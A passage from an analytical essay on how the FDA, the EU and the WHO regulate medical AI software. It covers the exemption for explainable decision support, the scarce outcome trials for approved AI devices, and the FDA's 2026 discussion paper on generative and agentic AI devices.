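3. It supports a health professional's decision about a patient without replacing her judgement.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

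The first condition keeps many of the best-known deep-learning systems under the FDA's authority. IDx-DR and mammography software analyse images, and the Taiwanese death-risk alert analyses a heart tracing, so they would be devices even if doctors could follow their reasoning. Software that advises patients directly is also a device. So is a sepsis alarm, because the FDA thinks a doctor in an emergency has no time to check the basis of the advice. The exemption mainly covers software that uses a patient's notes and test results to help doctors with decisions that aren't urgent.

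The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating who should use the software, for which patients, and what information it needs. They should also describe in plain language the software's general approach, the data behind it and the results of any clinical studies, including groups of patients for whom performance is untested or uneven. With each recommendation, the software should show the doctor the relevant facts about her patient and anything missing from the record. Much of this information is about testing rather than how the model reached its answer, so the condition combines evidence from testing with explanation, which philosophers often treat as rivals.

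Two of the FDA's examples show that whether a program counts as a device can depend on what it shows the doctor. Both programs use a patient's diagnosis and demographics to search a database of clinical studies, then rank approved treatments. The first ranks cancer drugs and gives the doctor the full study reports, a summary of how strong each study is, and a note of which ones best match the patient. The FDA doesn't treat it as a device. The second ranks treatments for depression but leaves out the full reports and the best matches, so it is a device. Its developer could avoid FDA review by adding the missing information, without any new evidence that patients do better.

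A third example is closer to the black boxes in the philosophical debate. A developer trains an algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinics to suggest what to do after a woman's yearly mammogram, working from the written report instead of the image. The algorithm is a device because the developer doesn't say exactly which information it uses, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables most influenced the advice. The developer might be able to supply that last item with a post hoc explanation. If so, the kind of explanation Babic and colleagues warn against would help the algorithm avoid being classed as a device.

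For software that qualifies, the doctor's review takes the place of the regulator's. The FDA wants developers to describe their validation studies, but nobody at the agency checks those studies before the product goes on sale. Relying on the doctor's review is reasonable for a program that looks up a guideline, since the doctor can read the guideline too, but it is less convincing for a statistical model. The FDA's guidance discusses automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. In Jabbour's experiment, heat maps did little to protect clinicians from bad advice. Evans and Ossorio asked in 2018 whether such software's output could be explained in terms a doctor would understand.

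Congress did add safeguards. The health secretary can bring a type of software back under the device rules if it is reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health. According to the FDA, the Act also requires a report every two years on the risks and benefits of the exempt software. Both safeguards depend on someone noticing the harm, which is hard when the harm is slightly worse decisions spread across many hospitals.

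### The 2026 revision

The FDA issued its revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. Critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the FDA made substantial changes to the guidance without asking for public comment, which is unusual.

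The revision is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still interprets the third condition as covering software that offers options, not directives. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. For example, a company could offer doctors a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The policy wouldn't cover the same program if it predicted a heart attack within 24 hours, or if it also used genetic data whose relevance nobody had established.

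The limit on genetic data matters for opaque AI because machine learning is attractive partly for finding associations nobody knew about. London calls a model that relies on such associations atheoretic. Under the guidance, it stays under FDA oversight, while a model that uses familiar risk factors may not. That seems right, because a doctor can't use her medical knowledge to check an association that is new to medicine.

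### What a device has to show

Software that counts as a medical device doesn't have to be interpretable. The evidence required depends mostly on the route to market. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, reports that most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer must show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale (the predicate). The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the differences mustn't raise new kinds of safety questions, and tests must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate. Many 510(k) applications contain no clinical study, and makers of imaging software can often rely on stored scans that experts have labeled.

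A company whose device has no suitable predicate can use the De Novo route if the device poses low or moderate risk. The FDA authorized IDx-DR this way in 2018 after reviewing its 900-patient trial, and companies with later eye-screening systems could then cite IDx-DR as their predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

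Acetaminophen products also reach American pharmacies on the basis of similarity. A company that follows the painkiller monograph doesn't need to test its tablets on patients, because they contain the same molecule as everyone else's. Equivalence is a weaker guarantee for neural networks, because two with the same intended use can make quite different mistakes. Small losses can also add up. If a regulator accepted each new device with a sensitivity up to two percentage points below its predicate's, the fifth successor could be ten points less sensitive than the original, even though every device had passed its comparison.

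Mesko counted more than 1,600 authorised AI devices in September 2026. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for studies of each AI device on the FDA's list up to December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
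| Trial results posted | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluation of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

The share backed by randomised trials must be even lower than these figures suggest, since 62% of the studies Lunde found were observational. The search could have missed trials in other countries' registries or under another product name, and it couldn't include tests that companies had reported only to the FDA. Many AI devices also have modest uses, such as sharpening a scan, for which a trial measuring deaths would make little sense. But even if Lunde missed nine out of ten evaluations of patients' health, the true share would be only about 2%. A new drug, by contrast, normally needs at least one adequate and well-controlled study in people.

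On 7 January 2026, the day after revising the decision-support guidance, the FDA withdrew a 2017 guidance document on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). The legal standards for devices remain, but developers have less general guidance on how to meet them.

### Changes planned in advance

A company that retrains an authorised model might normally need a new FDA review. It can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which the agency reviews along with the original product. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. For example, the company might propose retraining an eye-screening model on photographs from a new camera, and promise to release the new version only if sensitivity stays above 85% on a fresh set of images. It can then make that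 change without another FDA review. If it wanted the model to detect a second disease, it would probably need another application.

The FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The plans are a sensible compromise between freezing a model and letting its maker change it at will. But they work best for changes that a company can test on stored data, so a series of approved updates could improve a model's accuracy without anyone checking whether doctors still use it well.

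### Europe has no exemption for explained software

In December 2017 the European Union's highest court ruled that a program is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses. The FDA, by contrast, lists drug-interaction alerts among the functions that can be exempt from its device rules. In the EU, showing doctors how such a program works doesn't exempt it.

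Under the EU's medical device regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally at least in class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it. The manufacturer must also carry out a clinical evaluation that meets three requirements. It must show that the software's output has a scientifically supported link to the patient's condition, that the software produces this output accurately, and that the output is clinically useful for the intended patients and users. The first requirement calls for some medical theory about the disease, but not for a theory of how the model works internally.

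A manufacturer can base a clinical evaluation on published studies, existing data and, under strict conditions, evidence from an equivalent device, rather than a new trial. New clinical investigations are generally compulsory only for implants and devices in the highest risk class. Manufacturers must keep collecting clinical evidence after the product goes on sale, which London also wants. But the law doesn't require a randomised comparison with ordinary care.

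The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most AI devices that need review by a notified body. In Mukundan and colleagues' summary of the main duties, developers must manage risks, test the system and examine what their data really measure. They must also give users adequate information, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. The information must let a hospital interpret the output and use it properly, and the people overseeing the system must be able to overrule it. A developer can probably meet all these requirements for an opaque model by documenting its limits well.

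The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. This right applies to a separate list of uses, which includes emergency triage and decisions about who is eligible for public health services, but not ordinary diagnosis. This fits the view of Babic and colleagues that explanations matter most when a system helps share out scarce resources.

The Act's high-risk duties for medical devices were originally due to start in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed that most of them shouldn't apply directly to medical devices. Under either timetable, manufacturers don't have to meet these duties yet.

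The World Health Organization (WHO) goes further than either the American or the European rules by recommending both explanations and trials, but it can't stop a company from selling a product that has neither. In 2021 it listed explainability among its principles for AI in health. In its 2023 advice to regulators, it called randomised trials the gold standard for comparing clinical performance and suggested them for the riskiest tools, with other prospective tests for the rest.

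### Language models and software that acts alone

A general-purpose chatbot is hard to classify because a product's legal status depends largely on what its maker intends it for. A model sold to diagnose skin cancer is a device, but the status of a general assistant that people happen to ask about moles is much less clear. Makers can also describe health advice as "wellness" advice. For example, MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom, a diabetes company that sells glucose sensors without a prescription, began using generative AI in 2024 to turn customers' readings into personal wellness recommendations. Dexcom said it didn't need to apply to the FDA first.

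On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, including language models. The agency stresses on its page for the paper that it is neither guidance nor policy. Covington points out that the paper also leaves open which products are devices.

The FDA suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) contrasts a program that estimates someone's future risk of heart disease with one that tells a patient to seek emergency care. The FDA is also considering whether advice to patients is riskier than advice to doctors, since patients may be less able to spot a mistake. A chatbot's risk level could change within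 a single conversation if it starts by giving general information and ends by giving instructions.

The most novel idea is to assess generative AI devices somewhat as medical boards assess doctors. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency worries developers may be unable to test a representative sample of possible questions and answers. The FDA also cites two studies that describe generative AI as too broad, adaptive and opaque for the present device rules. Developers would instead benchmark the finished product's knowledge, reasoning, communication and safety, then confirm the results in a clinical setting. They might do this by using old patient records, running the system in a clinic without letting it affect care, asking clinicians to judge its answers, or carrying out a prospective study, which the FDA says may not always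 be necessary.

This approach should appeal to defenders of black boxes, because examiners license doctors without knowing how their brains work. But medical boards also rely on years of supervised practice, and they can assume that a doctor who treats pneumonia well won't fail at a simpler, untested task. Nobody can safely assume that about a language model. In addition, three of the four methods of confirmation measure the quality of answers rather than patient outcomes, and the Kenyan trial of GPT-4o shows that good answers may not lead to clearly better health.

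The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This monitoring might include repeating the benchmarks and having clinicians review samples of the output. It would also have to cover changes that the device maker didn't choose, because the supplier of the underlying language model may update it. Under another proposal, model suppliers could give the FDA confidential information about their models, which device makers could then cite in their applications. Regulators might then know more about a model than the doctors who use it do.

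The FDA has asked whether "agentic" systems, which plan and carry out several steps on their own, need extra evaluation, since people have fewer chances to review what they do. It has not yet proposed separate rules for them. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*), but binding rules may be years away.

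In July 2026 the FDA (2026) announced the first manufacturer in TEMPO, a pilot programme for digital health devices. *美國FDA推試點計畫 加速生成式AI醫療設備上市* (康, 2026), a Taiwanese news report based on the American outlet STAT, describes how the programme lets some generative AI devices reach patients before the FDA has authorised them, so that regulators can learn from real use. The companies Cadence and Limbic have products in the programme. Real use will reveal some faults, but without a comparison group it can't show a benefit any better than the Philadelphia study of Tylenol Elixir could.

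### Does anyone apply the standard that defenders want?

London's conditions are a useful test because he set them out in detail. The table compares the main legal routes on two of them, a limit on use and a comparative trial before sale. It also shows what explanation each route requires.

| Route | Limited to a stated use | Comparative trial before sale | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug, US | Yes | Normally | Not required |
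| Exempt decision support, US | Developer states the use | Not required | Doctor must be able to review the basis |
| 510(k) device, US | Yes | Seldom | Not required |
| Medical device, EU | Yes | Not usually | Information for users, with more to come under the AI Act |

None of the regulatory routes for software meets London's standard. Device regulators limit products to a stated use, and the European duty to keep collecting evidence covers part of what he wants after deployment. But he also asks for a trial that measures patients' health, and regulators usually accept evidence of accuracy, or of similarity to an older product, instead. Shah's phrase "judicious testing" is vague enough to fit the present rules, but he was comparing AI with drugs that had been through randomised trials.

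Regulators have some good reasons to ask for less. A trial large enough to detect a change in deaths can take years and involve tens of thousands of patients, which would be wasteful for a program that measures a bone. The same leniency is harder to defend for a system that influences who gets treated. A company that cites acetaminophen as a precedent for such a system should be able to name the trial in which its own product helped patients. For nearly all the AI devices on the FDA's list, Lunde found no such trial.

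The rules don't satisfy critics who want explanations either, because both the United States and Europe allow opaque devices to be sold. Mukundan and colleagues propose a rule that could satisfy many people on both sides. An institution would have to state exactly what it claims based on a system's output, give its evidence, and narrow or stop the use if the evidence failed. No regulator has adopted this rule, but a hospital could make it a condition of buying the software.
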